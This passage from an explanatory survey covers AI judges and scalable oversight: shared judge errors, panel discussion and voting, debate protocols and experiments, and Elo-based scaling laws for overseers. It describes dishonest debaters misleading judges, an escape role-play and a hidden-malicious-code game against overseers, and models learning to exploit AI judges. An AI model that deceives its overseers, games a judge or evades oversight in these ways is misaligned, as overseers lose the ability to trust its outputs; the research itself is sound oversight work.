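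A judge can show this preference without recognising a related model. If it shares a false belief with the model it is marking, it will accept the resulting answer from any source. Using a judge from a different company therefore isn't enough to remove the preference, and a panel of similar judges would repeat it. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as they become more capable. These studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may differ.

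### Shared errors without known answers

When two judges accept the same wrong answer, nothing alerts the developer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call this false agreement and give a formula for how often it happens. If the two judges accept shares e₁ and e₂ of the wrong answers, and φ is the correlation between these errors, then both accept a share

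e₁e₂ + φ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)).

Two judges that each accept 20% of wrong answers would both accept 4% of them if their errors were independent. If their errors correlate at φ = 0.39, they would both accept about 10%. More accurate judges can improve on this even if their errors are more alike. If each accepts only 10% of wrong answers and φ rises to 0.5, both accept 5.5%, although they share a larger fraction of their errors.

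The formula also explains why mixing model families achieved little in Gorbett and colleagues' own experiments. They tested 15 models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters on five sets of true and false claims. In most comparisons, they took each model's verdict from a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity, rather than from its written answer. With one type of probe, errors correlated at 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of the false claims. With another type, false agreement was slightly higher across families than within them. On average, the second model disagreed with only about 40% of the more accurate model's errors.

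Developers can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers by asking each judge about a claim and its opposite separately. Gorbett and colleagues use the example of "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". A judge that accepts both claims must be wrong about one. If two judges both accept both claims, they share an error, because they have accepted the same false claim.

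Suppose two judges examine 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10. In 6 of the 10, both also accept the true claim, so the check reveals at least 6 shared errors. In the other 4, both accept the false claim and reject the true one. These verdicts are consistent, and they would look the same if the facts were reversed and both judges were right. No analysis of unlabelled verdicts can find such errors without further assumptions.

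This hidden part can be large. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in writing were false, after adjustment for the models' tendency to answer yes. The check could establish only that 2–11% were false. It also reveals less about judges that rarely contradict themselves, because almost all their shared errors are consistent.

Gorbett and colleagues then trained a detector to identify false agreement from the models' internal activity. It scored 0.82 on familiar datasets, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but only about 0.65 on new ones. On familiar data, probes trained to tell true claims from false ones scored 0.90, so a more accurate judge was better at finding shared errors than the detector built for that task.

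*JuryProbe* (2026) estimates when a panel's judges are likely to miss the same false claims, and sends the risky acceptances to be checked against evidence.

### What discussion does to a panel

After an initial vote, judges can read each other's verdicts and reasons and then vote again. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, followed seven judges from seven companies through three rounds of discussion. The judges assessed 600 short programs, and Shu ran full sets of tests to determine which were correct. The judges first voted blind. In each later round, every judge saw the other six's latest verdicts, with up to 400 characters of reasoning from each, and voted again.

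On the 291 programs for which every judge gave a readable verdict in every round, a single round removed nearly all disagreement.

| Stage | Unanimous verdicts | Majority's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Blind vote | 39.5% | 91.8% |
| After round 1 | 95.2% | 92.4% |
| After round 2 | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| After round 3 | 99.3% | 92.4% |

In the first round, 96% of the judges that changed their verdicts moved towards the majority they had seen. Since that majority was usually right, the typical judge must have become more accurate. But the panel as a whole corrected only two of its 24 errors.

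*Unanimity Without Persuasion* takes its name from control experiments in which the judges received less information before voting again. The table covers the 280 programs with readable verdicts in every version.

| What the judges received before the second vote | Unanimous verdicts (of 280) |
|---|---|
| (First, blind vote) | 121 |
| Only an instruction to look again carefully | 234 |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 219 |
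| The others' real verdicts without reasons | 251 |
| The others' real verdicts and reasons | 263 |

Most of the new agreement appeared when the judges looked again without learning anything about the others. Showing them the others' reasons as well as their verdicts made only 12 more votes unanimous. Reasons might matter more in a discussion that allowed longer ones.

A developer can use disagreement among the judges to decide which verdicts to check. In the blind vote, 16 of the panel's 24 errors were on split votes. After the third round, all 22 remaining errors were unanimous. Shu also replaced one judge's vote at a time with the result of a partial set of program tests. This corrected the majority on two programs before discussion but changed no verdicts after it, since one vote can only change the outcome of a 4–3 split.

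A split vote was only a weak warning of error on these 291 programs, however. The blind panel was wrong on 9% of the split votes (16 of 176) and 7% of the unanimous ones (8 of 115), so checking only the split votes would have been little better than checking programs at random. The warning was much stronger on all 600 programs, where the blind majority was wrong on 35% of the 4–3 splits and 15% of the rest. Many of the closest cases dropped out later because a judge, usually Doubao-Seed-1.6, gave an unreadable reply. Shu repeated the analysis without that judge and found the same jump in agreement.

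The developer can avoid the loss by saving the blind votes and using them to choose which cases to check, whatever verdicts the judges reach later. If all seven judges agree after discussion, their agreement shouldn't count as seven separate confirmations.

Discussion reduced accuracy in *SLMJury*. Three judges gave separate verdicts, then criticised and revised them for up to five rounds, with a majority vote if they still disagreed. Three copies of Qwen3-4B scored 87.04%, compared with 87.81% for one copy alone. Copies of Phi-4-mini lost 0.69 points, and the best panel of different models scored 3.29 points below its strongest member. *SLMJury* suggests that a right-or-wrong verdict gives judges little to discuss, so a confident mistake can spread more easily than a correction.

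### Voting or talking

Studies of discussion often compare it with a single model, which gives discussion credit for the effect of having several answers. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the effect of discussion from the effect of having several answers by comparing discussion with a vote on the first answers. Five copies of a small model worked on seven sets of questions, most of which asked for answers rather than verdicts.

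| Model | One copy | Best form of discussion | Vote without discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

Much of the advantage of voting comes from one set of arithmetic problems, where Qwen scored 99% with a vote and 76% with the discussion in the table. Averaged over the other six sets, Qwen scored about the same either way (73.2% with a vote and 73.4% with discussion), while Llama still scored about two points higher with a vote.

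Choi and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, discussion doesn't improve answers on average. In their model, each agent keeps a tally for every possible answer and adds one to it whenever another agent gives that answer. If each agent is 60% likely to give the right answer, then on average 60% of the additions go to the right answer and the agent's belief in it stays at 60%. A single discussion can still move the group toward or away from the right answer.

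The proof assumes that agents count answers and don't evaluate reasons. If they could recognise sound arguments, right answers would influence them more than wrong ones, and the result would no longer hold. Choi and colleagues improved discussion by helping to preserve right answers from one round to the next.

Agents can check each other's reasoning on logic puzzles. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, used puzzles in which some players always tell the truth, some always lie, and one may do either. Three agents each worked out every player's role alone, then discussed the players one by one. The table shows the share of puzzles on which the group's combined answer had every role right.

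| Players in the puzzle | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17.3% | 69.3% |
| 6 | 6.0% | 46.7% |
| 8 | 3.3% | 36.0% |

These gains are far larger than any in the studies above, and they are gains over a vote as well as over a single agent. An agent can show that a proposed role contradicts a player's statement, and the others can verify this even if they hadn't noticed it. On a question of fact, another agent's reasons are often harder to check.

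Other features of the experiment may also have contributed. The agents had to reconsider each player separately, which gave them more time to reason, and a stronger model could break ties in the final vote. The first vote was also a low baseline, because individual agents solved 35.3% of four-player puzzles on average, twice as many as their combined vote did. Teams with strong members did best, and Wu and colleagues conclude that the strongest member limits what a team can achieve.

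The agents also tended to stay with a wrong majority. Agents that started a round in a wrong majority finished it with the right answer in only 3.6% to 34.4% of cases, depending on the model. Agents that started in a right majority kept the right answer more than 97% of the time.

### What a merging model can recover

A developer can also give all the answers to another model, which writes a final answer. Unlike voting, this method can choose a minority answer or combine parts of several. Most research on it concerns mathematical solutions, but the same limits apply to verdicts.

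Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, had a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, write eight solutions to each competition problem. A second copy of the model read all eight and wrote a final solution. The researchers also trained a version of this second copy on about 40,000 problems with known answers, rewarding it when its final answer was right.

| Method | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
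|---|---|---|
| One solution | 35.7% | 22.8% |
| Majority vote among eight | 45.9% | 26.7% |
| Merging model without training | 44.9% | 27.9% |
| Merging model after training | 50.0% | 32.1% |
| At least one of the eight is right | 61.4% | 44.3% |

Merging was about as good as voting until the model was trained to do it. Training added four or five points on these two competitions, but merging still often missed a right answer that was among the candidates. The training examples had to include both problems where the majority was right and problems where it was wrong. When Zhao and colleagues trained only on problems where the majority was wrong, the score on AIME 2025 was 46.1%, hardly better than voting.

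Other studies look only at cases in which a correct answer lost the vote. In *PoTRE* (2026), a merging step recovered between 22% and 41% of such answers. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports recovering 65% on school mathematics and 82% on competition problems with a method that examines the agents' reasoning. Voting recovers none of these answers by definition, but the recovery rate alone doesn't show that merging is better, because the merging model may also reject correct majority answers.

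When the majority was right, the auditing method gave a wrong answer in 2.7% of cases on school mathematics and 8.3% on competition problems. If we treat the majority as the first verdict, the break-even point c/(b + c) is about 96% on school mathematics and 91% on competition problems. The method beats voting if the majority is right less often than this among cases with at least one right answer.

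A model that overrules a majority can easily introduce more errors than it corrects. Shu cites an experiment by He and colleagues in which a model read the full record of a discussion and could overturn the result. Only 42.7% of its reversals were right, and overall accuracy fell by 1.37 points. A more cautious classifier, trained for the purpose, was right in 81.2% of its reversals.

Zhao and colleagues' trained model gained most when the eight solutions disagreed widely, and did no better than a vote when most of them agreed. If all the inputs contain the same wrong answer, a merging model can't select a better one and has to solve the problem itself. Wen and colleagues' critics rarely managed this when both answers they read were wrong.

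Judges that agree on a verdict may still give different reasons. If three judges reject a proof and each has found a different fault, a model that merges their reviews can produce a more complete list than any one of them. It could also notice that a judge's reasons contradict its verdict. But if all three accept the proof and none mentions a fault, the merging model has to find any fault itself, like any other reviewer.

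## Debate before a weaker judge

A reviewer that couldn't solve the relativity problem could still follow the objection that a cosine is never greater than 1. Debate is a procedure for giving a judge objections like this. In the version Irving and colleagues proposed, two models take turns making short statements in defence of their answers, and training rewards each model only for persuading the judge. This should make the judge's task easier if lying is harder than refuting a lie.

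### How a dispute narrows to one small point

Irving and colleagues use the example of counting primes. Suppose one model, Alice, claims there are 19 primes below 64, when there are 18. The judge has time to test only one number. The opposing model, Bob, asks Alice to split her total between the two halves of the range, then disputes the count he thinks is wrong. They keep halving the disputed range until one number is left for the judge to test.

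| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits her count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–63 | 19 | 18 | 11 in 0–31, 8 in 32–63 |
| 32–63 | 8 | 7 | 4 in 32–47, 4 in 48–63 |
| 48–63 | 4 | 3 | 2 in 48–55, 2 in 56–63 |
| 48–55 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 48–51, 1 in 52–55 |
| 48–51 | 1 | 0 | 1 in 48–49, 0 in 50–51 |
| 48–49 | 1 | 0 | 48 is not prime, 49 is |

Bob can always find a false half, because two true counts can't add up to a false total. After six splits, Alice has to defend the claim that 49 is prime, and the judge rejects it because 49 is 7 × 7. If Alice had started with the true count, she could have answered every challenge truthfully, and Bob would have ended up disputing a true statement. The debate stays short because Alice and Bob split only the half that Bob disputes, so 40 splits are enough for a range of a trillion numbers.

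Irving and colleagues use complexity theory to describe which questions debate could help a judge settle. Their idealised judge is a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, it can answer only questions that are quick to solve. If one model shows it a proposed solution, it can also settle questions whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check, such as sudoku puzzles. If a second model may reply, the judge can settle whether some first move works against every reply, and each further statement lets it settle questions that involve one more move.

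With a polynomial number of statements, the judge can decide any problem in *PSPACE*, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is finding perfect play in a board game with a limited number of moves. The proof relies on a known result that turns every PSPACE problem into the question of whether the first player has a winning strategy in a game where a quick check of the moves determines the winner. If two debaters play this game optimally, the outcome gives the answer.

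The theorem lets the debaters use unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes protocols in which the honest side can win with only polynomial effort. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that the judge needs to check very few places in the transcript. The number grows with the logarithm of the question's length, so doubling the length adds only a fixed number of checks. A dishonest debater may still build an argument whose flaw its opponent can't find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a protocol meant to prevent this.

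### What the final judge has to get right

If both debaters play optimally, the judge has to be reliable only on the last small point. A judge that would get 60% of the original yes/no questions right but 99% of the small points right would decide 99% of the debates correctly. If it got only 60% of the small points right, it would gain nothing from the debate, however strong the debaters were. Both figures assume that the judge's errors are random, because a debater that could predict them would steer the dispute towards them.

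Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof that is thousands of pages long and covers mathematics the judge has never seen. One model says the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729, and the two models argue until their disagreement narrows to a single logical step. The judge needs to know enough mathematics to check that step, but it doesn't have to understand the rest of the proof.

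The judge must also treat the last point as decisive. A debater that loses it loses the debate, even if its other arguments were convincing. This rule suits a proof or a count, where one false step invalidates the result. It is less suitable for a conclusion that rests on many pieces of weak evidence, because removing one may change little. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each piece, so that an opponent can win only by attacking one the debater has overstated.

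The first experiment in "AI safety via debate" used images instead of arguments. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were chosen at random, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. Then an honest and a dishonest player, each arguing for a different digit, took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The honest player won on 88.9% of the images, where a win required the judge to pick the correct digit against each of the nine wrong ones. Its win rate fell to 74.4% when the dishonest player didn't have to name a digit in advance, which suggests that debaters should have to commit to an answer.

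### Experiments with a hidden text

The first successful experiments with written arguments gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't read. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people debated questions about short stories before human judges, who saw only the arguments and short quotations. The judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after *consultancy*, in which a single debater argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. With GPT-4 as the debater, the two methods did equally well. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) did find a difference with AI debaters. AI judges were right 76% of the time after debate, 54% after consultancy and 48% without help. Human judges were right 88%, 78% and 60% of the time. The AI judges became more accurate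 when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when the consultants were. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic, in which no text was hidden from the judge. Debate beat consultancy when the consultant's answer was assigned at random, but on the tasks without a hidden text it didn't consistently beat a judge that answered the question alone.

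A judge that reviews another model's verdict can usually see both the question and the answer. Debaters can then help only by pointing out something the judge could have found but didn't. Debate can also do better than consultancy without doing better than the judge alone, because a consultant that has to defend wrong answers half the time may mislead the judge.

### Five pairings on code and logic puzzles

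*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) avoids both problems. In its debates, every model has access to the problem and the answer, and none has to defend an answer it assesses as wrong. A model called the proposer writes an answer. A critic, the same model in another role, agrees or disagrees, and both argue for their positions over two rounds. A weaker judge then labels the answer right or wrong. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its answer without a critic.

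The known answers came from hidden tests for 976 competitive programming problems and from the solutions to 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. In these puzzles, a model has to infer a rule from pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by *macro-F1*. For each label, "right" and "wrong", the F1-score is

2T / (2T + F + M),

where T is the number of answers that the judge correctly gave that label, F is the number it wrongly gave that label, and M is the number that deserved the label but didn't get it. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores, so the rarer label counts as much as the more common one. The lenient judge in the first table scores 0.95 for right answers but only 0.29 for wrong ones, and its macro-F1 is 0.62. A judge that accepted all 100 answers would be slightly more accurate but have a macro-F1 of only 0.48.

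The table shows how much debate improved macro-F1 over consultancy, in points out of 100, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Tasks solved alone: debater / judge | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
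| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

In the three successful pairings, debate helped mainly by making judges less likely to accept wrong answers. For the Qwen3.5-35B judge, wrongful acceptances fell from 16.0% to 8.7% of all verdicts, while wrongful rejections stayed at about 3.5%. Extra text alone doesn't explain the gain. In both Qwen pairings, the researchers also added a second consultant that wrote and defended its own answer. The larger Qwen judge improved by only 2.1 points, which could be chance, and the smaller one got 5.6 points worse.

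### What the critic has to add

Elasky and colleagues explain the split between the pairings with two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of taking them on trust. The accuracies below are calculated from their published error counts. "Judge alone" means a judge that saw only the problem and the answer.

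| Judge | Judge alone | Critic's own verdict | Judge after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 78% | 89% | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76% | 91% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 63% | 78% | 81% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 83% | 80% | 83% |
| Qwen3-4B | 75% | 76% | 78% |

The critic was 11 to 15 points more accurate than the judge in the successful pairings, and at most two points more accurate in the others. After a successful debate, the judge was about as accurate as the critic, so the developer could have used the critic's verdict directly and got nearly the same labels, just as a developer with a more accurate blind reviewer can skip the first judge. A separate judge still helps protect against a critic that tries to mislead, but this experiment barely tests that protection because the critics could take whichever side they believed.

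To find out whether judges checked the critic's claims, the researchers had Claude Opus read transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict and label whether the judge had done its own work, such as tracing the code. The three successful judges had done so in at least 91% of these debates. gpt-oss-20B had done so in 82% of consultancies but 31% of debates, and Qwen3-4B in 67% of consultancies and 53% of debates. These two judges seem to have done less of their own checking when a critic was present. No person verified Opus's labels, but a few mislabelled transcripts would not explain a drop from 82% to 31%.

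One programming problem is to construct a tree with a given number of nodes and a given sum of subtree sizes. The proposer's program failed to reject some sums that no tree can have. Without a critic, the Qwen3.5-35B judge traced the sample inputs, found nothing wrong and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out that a tree with n nodes has a sum of at least 2n − 1. The judge then created a three-node test that neither debater had used, and found that the program returned a tree with the wrong sum.

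On another problem, the critic told the judge, gpt-oss-20B, that the program failed for the input 0. The program would have printed 4 instead of 1. The judge wrongly replied that the code had a special case for 0, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

Elasky and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis, because five pairings are too few to establish it. Neither condition held in the two unsuccessful pairings, so the data can't show whether a good critic would help a judge that doesn't check. The successful pairings also used the most capable models. The two null results are compatible with gains of up to about three to five points.

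A further experiment supports the requirement that the critic be better than the judge. The researchers kept the transcripts from the first pairing and replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the model that had written both sides of the debate. They also tried simpler instructions. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and work through an example itself, which seems to have led the smaller judge to reject correct answers.

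| Judge and instructions | Macro-F1, answer only | Macro-F1, consultancy | Macro-F1, debate | Gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35B, original | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 | +14.0 points |
| 35B, simpler | 0.746 | 0.774 | 0.847 | +7.3 points |
| 122B, original | 0.801 | 0.805 | 0.837 | +3.3 points |
| 122B, simpler | 0.788 | 0.820 | 0.839 | +1.9 points |

The judges' scores after debate were nearly the same in all four versions. The gain from debate shrank because the judges' scores without a critic rose. About half of the original 14-point gain came from instructions that lowered the smaller judge's score when it had no critic. When the judge was the same model as the critic and had the simpler instructions, the remaining gain was small enough to be due to chance.

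The later rounds made no measurable difference. In the successful pairings, judges that saw only the answer and the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict as those that read the full debate in 94–99% of cases. For the two Claude models, the short version cost $0.76 per puzzle instead of $1.55. In Irving and colleagues' theory, by contrast, a dispute may need many steps before the judge can settle it. The later rounds may have added little in these tasks because a single failing input or mismatched grid is already small enough for the judge to check.

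### Human and AI judges of the same debates

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on little-known facts about science and technology. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false statement. In a pair about US policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, the true statement is that the government banned them, and the false one is that it funded exploratory research and then lost interest. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the statements over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. Judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate.

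With debate, human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (from 38 to 53 right answers out of 92). Judges who questioned a single consultant instead went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement with debate would be unlikely if debate had no effect (p = .028), but those judges started below the 50% expected from guessing. If all 92 had guessed, they would get 53 or more right about 9% of the time. The nine-point difference between the final scores for debate and consultancy could also be chance in groups this small.

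The results for AI judges were mixed. The p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if debate made no difference.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | .068 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < .01 |

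Claude Sonnet 4 also got worse after consultancy, falling from 84.4% to 76.6%, so reading a persuasive argument for a false statement may have hurt it in both formats.

The difference between people and models depends partly on their accuracy before the debate. If we treat the judge's first choice as a first verdict and its second choice as a review, the break-even condition c/b > p/(1 − p) applies, where p is now that initial accuracy. To improve, the human judges had to correct wrong choices at more than 0.7 times the rate at which they spoiled right ones, and Claude Sonnet 4 at more than 5.8 times. A debate that produced the same two rates in both could therefore have helped the people and hurt the model. All the AI judges in the table except Gemma were also far more accurate after the debate than the people were.

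Carro and colleagues also ran a version in which the judges' starting points were more similar. They gave each AI judge a general belief about the topic, true in half the cases and false in the other half, so most judges started near 50% accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro then rose from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, while GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 hardly changed. The judges had been instructed to answer from their assigned point of view, so a judge that kept a false belief after the debate may just have been following that instruction.

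*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports more favourable results for AI judges. Debate beat consultancy for every type of judge in the study, human or AI. AI judges instructed to take on the characteristics of particular people were the most accurate, at 78.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that the two studies may differ in how strongly the assigned beliefs overrode what the models already knew.

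### Juries for debates

Irving and colleagues suggested that a majority vote among several judges might help if single judges weren't good enough. Carro and colleagues tested this by putting their human judges' answers into small groups and taking a vote in each. The majority vote was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When more confident judges' votes counted for more, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% (p = .028 in both cases). The individual judges in this analysis were right about 61% of the time after the debate, so most of the improvement came from the debate, and voting added only a few points. In groups that talked after reading the debate, the discussion didn't improve individual accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after.

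The AI juries had three or seven members, usually all copies of Claude Sonnet 4. In half of the juries, the researchers gave a bare majority of the members the true belief about the topic, and in the other half they gave a bare majority the false belief. A vote that followed these beliefs would be right about half the time, so any higher accuracy had to come mostly from the debate. With three judges, accuracy after the debate rose from 50.5% to 53.8% under majority voting and from 52.5% to 55.3% under weighted voting, but neither increase was significant. Seven judges did not do significantly better than three.

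Discussion did the most harm when the judges had to agree. Accuracy in three-judge juries fell from 49.0% after the debate to 44.0% after the discussion. When judges were free to disagree, those in the minority still changed their answers more often than those in the majority (25.1% compared with 8.2%). Outvoted judges that were right still gave up their answer in 25.8% of cases, while those that were wrong switched to the right answer in only 17.7%.

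More varied juries did better. In seven-judge juries that drew on five different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Outvoted judges that were wrong switched to the right answer in 27.8% of cases, while those that were right gave up their answer in only 11.1%. The members of the varied juries also had different assigned personalities, so the effect of the models can't be separated from that of the personalities. Carro and colleagues didn't test voting without discussion in varied juries. In Shu's panel of seven different models, however, discussion corrected almost none of the majority's errors.

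### Larger gaps and chains of overseers

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied what happens as the model under review becomes much stronger than its judge. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and an opponent that tries to get past it. Each player has an Elo rating, as in chess. If the overseer's rating is G and the opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability

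1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

An overseer has a 50% chance when the ratings are equal and a 9% chance when its rating is 400 points lower. The researchers compared these ratings with each model's general ability, taken from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. They assumed that skill at a game stays flat until a model is able enough to play, then rises linearly with general ability, and levels off when further ability no longer helps.

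The researchers tested debate and three other games. In Mafia, players try to identify a hidden killer among them. In a programming game, the opponent hides a malicious change in code and the overseer looks for it. In a role-play, an AI tries to escape from the company that built it. More capable judges did better in debate, but more capable debaters did no better at misleading them. This is plausible when the same model argues both sides, because a stronger liar then faces a stronger opponent. The pattern held on three of four question sets. On the fourth, more capable judges did hardly any better either.

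Engels and colleagues then estimated how often oversight would succeed against an opponent 400 points above the overseer in general ability. The estimates are 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for the programming game and 9.4% for the role-play. A judge that picks a side at random wins 50% of debates, while random players almost never win the other games, so debate isn't necessarily the best method. The debate experiments used only 20 questions from each set and models from early 2025 or before, so the exact figures may not apply to current models.

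These estimates already allow for chains, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, because a model that gets past its overseer can't be trusted to check the next one. Smaller gaps between models make each check easier but require more checks, any of which could fail.

Suppose the last model is 800 points above the first overseer in general ability, and skill at the game rises point for point with general ability. Suppose also that an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability. The formula then gives these chances of success.

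| Steps | Ability gap at each step | Success at each step | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 points | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 points | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 points | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 points | 85% | 27% |

A chain of four steps is best here, though it still fails two times out of three. Without the 400-point advantage, a single step would be best, and it would succeed only about 1% of the time. In this model, a chain helps only if each overseer can beat an opponent of its own general ability. In the programming game, the overseers had this advantage at first, but the attackers gained more from extra ability than the overseers did. Two steps were best for moderate gaps, and for larger gaps a chain was no better than a single overseer.

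## How a persuasive debater can win while wrong

Debate relies on the hope that a false answer is harder to defend than to refute. A judge may still side with the wrong debater because it is swayed by style and confidence, because it backs down when challenged, or because it can't find the flaw in a long argument. These problems need different remedies. For example, requiring debaters to write plainly may weaken the effect of style, but it won't expose a flaw that nobody can find.

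Some wrong verdicts don't require a persuasive opponent. Khan and colleagues traced most of the wrong verdicts in their debates to the honest debater (the one with the right answer), which often chose poor quotations. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates in which their strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had picked the wrong side. In 11 of the 12 debates on logic questions, the judge made a logical error of its own, although the honest debater had often pointed out the real flaw. In the 12 debates about common misconceptions, the most common cause was an ambiguous question, which the dishonest debater interpreted to suit its answer.

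### Style and confidence

In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) had AI judges choose between a calm true answer and a forceful false one. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a question set about common misconceptions. For "Can sharks get cancer?", for example, one copy of a model neutrally explained that they can. A second copy, instructed to be emotional and admit no doubt, argued that they can't. A third copy read both answers in random order, picked one and rated its confidence. Both answers had the same word limit, which ranged from 30 to 300 words. The experiment used five small open models.

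They call the share of questions on which the judge picks the false answer the *persuasion override rate*. A second version gives more weight to confident mistakes:

weighted rate = (total confidence in the false answers picked) / (total confidence in all answers picked).

A judge that picks the false answer on 3 of 10 questions has an override rate of 30%. If its confidence is 0.9 on those three and 0.6 on the other seven, its confidence-weighted rate is 2.7/6.9, or 39%.

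For most of the models, the weighted rate was lowest with a limit of 90–120 words. Agarwal and Khanna suggest that very short answers give the judge too little to go on, while long ones leave more room for rhetoric. Most models also had a higher weighted rate on ordinary questions than on those designed to mislead models.

The experiment can't separate the effect of style from any tendency the judge already had to pick the false answer. The false answer was always argued forcefully, and models tend to repeat the misconceptions in TruthfulQA anyway. A judge might have picked many of the same false answers if both sides had written neutrally. A better test would also use the forceful style for the true answer.

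Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested human judges using four detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The researchers had one side's arguments rewritten to be longer, use more jargon, contain logical fallacies or put more emphasis on information the judge had seen early on. They left the other side's text unchanged. Each of 369 people judged one of 68 debates, of which 64 were altered and four were not.

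Rewriting one side's arguments moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). In an otherwise even debate, a side would win about 59% of the time with the rewritten arguments and about 41% of the time against them. The researchers rewrote the true side's arguments as often as the false side's, so the shift comes from the rewriting and not from the strength of the case. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was significant on its own, and the study is too small to rank the techniques.

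The researchers also selected the altered debates for their effect on AI judges. Six AI models first judged each debate, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model moved towards the altered side and none moved away. They regenerated the others until they passed. Ordinary jargon or padding might therefore have a smaller effect than the 8.6 points measured here. But a dishonest debater with access to similar models could select its arguments in the same way. It might not even need to do so deliberately, since *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that models trained against an AI judge can learn to exploit it.

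Recognising the rewriting may help a judge resist it. The 88 people who correctly said which side's arguments were biased chose that side 48% of the time, and the others chose it 63% of the time. But they identified the biased side after giving their verdicts, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. Among people who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Liu and colleagues suggest asking judges to assess the evidence for each claim before they decide, but they haven't tested whether this improves verdicts.

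### Speaking order and the debater's own beliefs

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) compared two debate formats. Four models debated one another on 145 moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. In one format, both debaters wrote their arguments at the same time, while in the other, the second debater read the first one's latest argument before writing. In that second format, the debater who went second won far more often than chance would explain in every pairing but one.

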